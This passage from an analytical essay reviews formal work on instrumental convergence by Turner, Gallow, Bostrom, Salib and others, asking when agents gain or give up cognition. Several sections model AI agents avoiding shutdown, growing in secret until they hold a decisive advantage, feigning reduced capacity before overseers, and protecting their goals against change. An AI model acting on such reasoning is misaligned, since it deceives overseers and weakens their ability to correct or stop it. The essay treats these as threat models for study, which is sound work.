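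In the simplest example, each region is a row of 1s and 0s. The agent can burn a digit, which destroys it and releases one unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1. Suppose region A contains three 1s, region B contains three 0s, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in B. Using only B, it can burn one 0 to change another, which gives it one 1. By burning everything in A, it can change all three. Even if it also valued each 1 in A a fifth as much as a 1 in B, it would do better by burning A, for a total value of 3, than by leaving A alone, for a total of 1.6.

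The proof assumes that resources never harm an agent, because they only give it more freedom to act. A driver in Chicken who gains by being unable to swerve is an exception.

The model also provides little information about intelligence, because its agent always finds the best strategy without using any resources to search for it. Better reasoning would therefore be worthless to the agent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest representing computing power as a resource that lets the agent act more often than once every hundred turns, but they consider this solution ad hoc. They think modeling agents with limited reasoning might reveal incentives to acquire computing power and become more rational.

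Their theorem can even imply that an agent will shrink its own cognition. Suppose one region contains the hardware for an ability the agent will never use again. The agent is then indifferent to the state of that region, so it will dismantle the hardware if it can turn it into something useful elsewhere.

### Keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, look for behaviour that is optimal under many different reward functions. They use Markov decision processes, which consist of states and rules for how each action leads from one state to another. Suppose an agent can go through a left door to one room or a right door to a choice of two, and must stay permanently in whichever room it enters. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the rooms in six ways, and the best room is on the right in four of them.

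Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the options after one action include a copy of all the options after another, plus some extra ones, then for any assignment of rewards to states, at least as many rearrangements of those rewards favour the first action as favour the second. In many models, switching an agent off puts it in a single state it can never leave, so most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown.

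The theorem suggests that agents will tend to prefer reversible cuts to permanent ones. An agent that archives a skill can still do everything it could have done after deleting the skill, and it can also restore the skill. But the theorem doesn't apply if deleting the skill lets the agent reach an outcome it couldn't reach otherwise. A driver who wears a blindfold gives up the chance to swerve, but can now reach an outcome in which the other driver swerves.

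Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as roughly the average reward it could obtain from there, taken over many possible reward functions. For an agent choosing between rooms, where each room's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, this average is 1/2 with one room, 2/3 with two and 3/4 with three. But an action that leads to more power isn't always more likely to be optimal. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an example in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the first is optimal only a third of the time. Similarly, if a long road leads to three towns and a short one leads to two of them, a traveller should take the long road only to reach the third town.

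Thorstad's main objection is that the result depends on how the modeller counts states. He imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can do things like count sheep but can never leave. If Dreamland has 98 states and the world outside has two, the best state will be in Dreamland in 98 percent of the possible arrangements. In the same way, a modeller could make stupidity look attractive by listing many separate ways to be stupid. Thorstad accepts the natural reply that an agent would see all these states as much the same, but points out that the argument then depends on what agents value, which the theorem was supposed to avoid.

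Like the agent that gathers resources, an agent in this model has a perfect strategy without having to work to find it. Other agents can appear only as part of the fixed rules of its environment. The theorem therefore supports keeping abilities when doing so has no drawbacks, but it doesn't address whether they justify the resources needed to maintain them, or whether it harms an agent when others know it has them.

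### Agents with random goals

Gallow asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent if we knew nothing about its desires. He assigns a random value to each way the world could turn out. These values are independent, have the same average, and are as likely to be above the average as below it by any given amount. An agent with two options is then equally likely to prefer either one, whatever they are.

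Gallow finds that when the agent has three or more options, it is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. Suppose it can make one of two changes whose results it can predict exactly, or enhance its cognition, which could lead to any of four equally likely results. The expected value of the enhancement is an average of four random values, so it is less likely to be very high or very low than the value of a single result. If the values follow a normal distribution, the agent will choose enhancement about 28 percent of the time and each of the other changes about 36 percent of the time.

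Gallow also finds that agents tend to preserve their desires and to favour acts that give them more choices later, but he finds no general tendency to seek cognitive enhancement. If anything, he thinks enhancement may leave more to chance, because an agent can't easily predict what it will choose once it is smarter.

But this analysis may miss the main reason for wanting intelligence, which is that it helps an agent get the outcome it prefers. In Gallow's result about two options, each act has the same likely consequences whatever the agent wants. Suppose instead that two closed boxes contain different prizes, and the agent must pick one at random unless it first enhances its cognition enough to tell them apart. If it cares only about the prize, it will always choose enhancement. If it also has random desires about whether it gets the prize as an enhanced or an ordinary agent, it will choose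 enhancement about 70 percent of the time. So even under Gallow's own assumptions, agents can tend to seek intelligence when it lets them choose better later.

The remaining 30 percent comes from assuming that an agent is at least as likely to dislike being smarter as to like it. That may be reasonable if we know nothing about the agent, but Gallow and Thorstad both recognise that designers don't choose desires at random.

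Gallow discusses the time that thinking takes, but his theorems don't include it. He notes that a longer list of options takes longer to consider, so an agent may reasonably prefer a shorter one. Visibility matters in one of his examples, a version of Newcomb's problem in which an evidential agent gives up 90 paper clips to avoid learning the prediction and ends up with 9. If it could commit to a plan, it would keep 99.

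### How much intelligence is enough?

Nearly every agent would rather have some intelligence than none, but this doesn't mean it would prefer a vast amount to a moderate one. Sharadin makes this point about resources in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. He argues that an action promotes a goal only relative to an alternative that would make the goal less likely. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop needs a dollar, but a million dollars won't make them any more likely to get it than one dollar would.

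Bostrom had considered a similar case, an agent that wants exactly 32 paper clips. After making them, it might keep gathering resources to count and inspect them repeatedly, since each check slightly raises the probability that it has succeeded. He adds that the agent would continue only as long as nothing else had a higher expected utility.

Suppose success is worth 1, there is a 0.1 percent chance that something is wrong with the clips, and each check would find and correct half of any remaining errors. The first check is worth 0.0005, the second 0.00025, and so on. The agent never has a reason to stop if checks use no resources, but it should stop after three if each one uses resources worth 0.0001 to it. Even a very small use of resources therefore limits how much thinking this agent wants to do.

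Sharadin's argument leaves out such drawbacks, because it compares actions only by how likely they make the goal. It also doesn't settle how many goals are like buying gum. Proving as many theorems as possible has no natural stopping point, and even a limited goal may need great intelligence if it is as hard as curing a disease.

### The first superintelligence

Bostrom thinks an agent would value cognitive enhancement very highly if its goals were fairly unbounded and it could become the first superintelligence. Being first might give it a decisive advantage and let it shape the future according to its preferences.

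Both conditions matter. Suppose an agent is sure to get 1 unit of what it wants if it stays as it is. If it tries to become the first superintelligence, it has a 10 percent chance of getting 1,000 units and otherwise gets nothing. An agent that values every unit equally expects 100 units from trying. An agent that has no use for more than 5 units expects only 0.5 useful units, so it should stay as it is.

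For an agent with open-ended goals in this position, the effort of thinking is a weak reason not to seek more intelligence. It should avoid useless calculations, but only to free computing power for useful ones. It also has little reason to rely on an adviser, because the adviser might become the first superintelligence instead. If the agent doubts its own reasoning, the high stakes give it more reason to improve it before acting.

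Other agents' reactions matter more, because rivals and overseers may be able to stop the agent until it has a decisive advantage. Visible growth could therefore be dangerous, which might lead the agent to wait, grow in secret, or accept limits that others can check. Once it has the advantage, it no longer needs anyone's trust and can ignore most threats, so the benefits of visible weakness seem temporary in this case. However, giving up the wrong ability could prevent the agent from gaining the advantage first.

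Even then, the agent might not be sure that nobody is watching. Bostrom notes that a superintelligence might suspect it is living in a simulation run by another superintelligence, which could give it various reasons for acting, depending on what kind of simulation it expected. He also says we don't fully understand how agents should behave if they are unsure whether other powerful agents exist.

Bostrom lists five reasons why a superintelligence without significant rivals might still choose not to develop a technology. He doesn't apply them to cognition, but each has a counterpart there:

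| Reason not to develop a technology | Example involving cognition | Does it support giving up an existing ability? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent will have no use for it | A skill for bargaining with rivals that no longer exist | Yes, if the ability takes resources to keep |
| Developing it costs too much, or the benefits come too late | Years of research to plan slightly faster | No, because the agent has already paid for the ability |
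| A final value forbids it | A method of reading people's private thoughts | Yes, if the value also forbids having the ability |
| It could make the agent less stable, or a breakdown more harmful | A design that lets parts of the agent make their own plans | Yes, if the agent can't make the ability safe |
| The agent has made a binding promise not to develop it | A promise to former rivals not to build a better code-breaker | Only if the promise covers abilities it already has |

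None of these reasons would lead such an agent to reduce its intelligence in general. They concern particular abilities, and the agent might use the resources it saved to improve other abilities.

### An improved version with different goals

An agent might have to risk changing its goals to become more intelligent. Salib bases his argument against self-improvement partly on goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns to pursue something that only correlated with reward during training. A system rewarded for making paper clips might come to value bending metal. If it trained an improved version of itself with the same rewards, the new version might discover that casting clips is more efficient and come to value casting instead. The original would regard the new version as a failure, even though it made more clips.

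An AI might be unable to copy its goals directly into a successor, because what a neural network has learned to value is spread across billions of parameters. Salib argues that the risk of the goals changing is the same whether the AI builds a successor or modifies itself. If the goals did change, the new system would try to protect its new goals and wouldn't change back.

Suppose an AI expects to achieve 1 unit of its goal if it stays as it is. An improved version would achieve 3 units if it kept the same goal, and none if it didn't. The AI should improve itself only if its goal has more than a one-in-three chance of surviving. Two of Bostrom's convergent goals, cognitive enhancement and protecting final goals, conflict here. Gallow's analysis supports protecting final goals more clearly than it supports cognitive enhancement.

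Salib argues that an AI's behaviour will depend on the order in which it learns to improve itself, to recognise the risk, and to ensure an improved version shares its goals. Three of the six possible orders lead to a pause. In the other three, the AI can protect its goals before it recognises the danger or before it can improve itself, so it never needs to pause. Salib thinks recognising the risk is the easiest of the three abilities and protecting goals the hardest. He therefore predicts that AIs would prefer to pause at roughly human-level ability.

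The economist Joshua Gans earlier reached a similar conclusion with formal models. Salib notes that Gans assumed an AI could improve itself only by building narrower systems specialised in gaining power, and could not make those systems share its goals. Salib's argument doesn't need these assumptions.

Some improvements might carry little risk of changing an agent's goals, such as running on more processors or using a faster algorithm that the agent can prove gives the same answers. Salib accepts that faster hardware is relatively safe, though he warns that a mind running much faster might develop new priorities. Competition could also make waiting worse. If rivals would overtake an unimproved AI and leave it with only 0.3 units, it should improve itself as long as its goal has more than a 10 percent chance of surviving. However, Salib expects AIs to be better than humans at agreeing not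 to race.

This argument supports staying the same much more than shrinking. A smaller version trained from scratch might also learn different goals, and removing an ability by retraining could disturb goals stored in the same parameters. The argument could justify one narrow cut, in which an AI that didn't trust itself to resist a risky upgrade removed its own ability to carry one out.

### Shrinking now to think more later

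Defenders of convergence can reply that most of these reductions are local or temporary. The driver takes the blindfold off after the encounter. An AI system that keeps untrusted text away from its planner still reads that text with another model. A language model that replaces its context with a summary can work longer.

Some cuts also pay for later growth. Suppose an agent sells half its computers and uses the money to build a system that will give it three times its original computing power after a year. It does half as much thinking as usual in the first year, but its total thinking catches up three months into the second, so judging it by the first year alone would be misleading.

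In other cases, an agent reduces its own cognition by moving the thinking to another system. Bostrom points out that software agents might copy themselves, exchange memories and download skills, so it may make more sense to track a goal over time than a particular program. If an agent builds a more capable successor with the same goal and then shuts itself down, more intelligence serves that goal than before.

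This defence explains many of the examples, but if every loss counted as growth somewhere else, the claim about convergence would be empty. An agent would be a clear exception if it ended up with less total cognition serving its goal and was better off for it. One that wants as many paper clips as possible by a fixed date could be an example. Suppose its computers contain enough metal for 1,000 clips, and their planning adds 10 clips a day. If the agent can carry out a simple plan without them, it should turn them into clips once fewer than 100 days remain. It will have no later use for a better computer, so it has no reason to save the metal for one.

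### Limits, deadlines and observers

Many agents will be unlike Bostrom's potential first superintelligence. Some have goals they can achieve with the abilities they already have. Gallow gives the example of an agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, and enhancing its cognition would delay the delivery.

Limited goals give an agent a strong reason not to grow, but a weaker reason to shrink. An agent that wants only 32 paper clips doesn't care how much electricity it uses after making them, so it gains nothing by switching off its processors. To have a reason to shrink, it must also want something that its cognition uses up, or deal with others who respond to how capable it is.

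Even an agent with open-ended goals can also decline to grow because the benefits come too late. Suppose enhancement would stop an agent's work for 10 years and then double its output forever. If the agent values each year's output 5 percent less than the previous year's, it should accept the delay, because the doubled output would be worth about 20 percent more than carrying on without enhancement. If it values each year's output 10 percent less, it should refuse, because enhancement would be worth about 30 percent less than carrying on.

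Powerful observers can give an agent a reason to shrink. Suppose an AI's overseers might shut it down if it seems too capable. If it keeps running, it will achieve 10 units of its goal at its current capacity, or 8 at a reduced capacity. If the overseers would certainly accept the weaker version, the AI should shrink when its risk of shutdown at its current capacity is above 20 percent. This holds only if the AI can't satisfy them in a less drastic way, such as by letting them monitor it, and if they can tell a real reduction from a pretence.

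An agent may also have reason to remove an ability if it doubts that its goals will stay the same. Suppose it thinks that someone may change its goals, and that it can't prevent this. Keeping a certain ability would gain it 5 units of value if its goals stay the same, but a version with different goals would use the ability to do 10 units of damage by the agent's present standards. The agent should remove the ability if the chance of such a change is more than one in three, even if the ability takes no resources to maintain.
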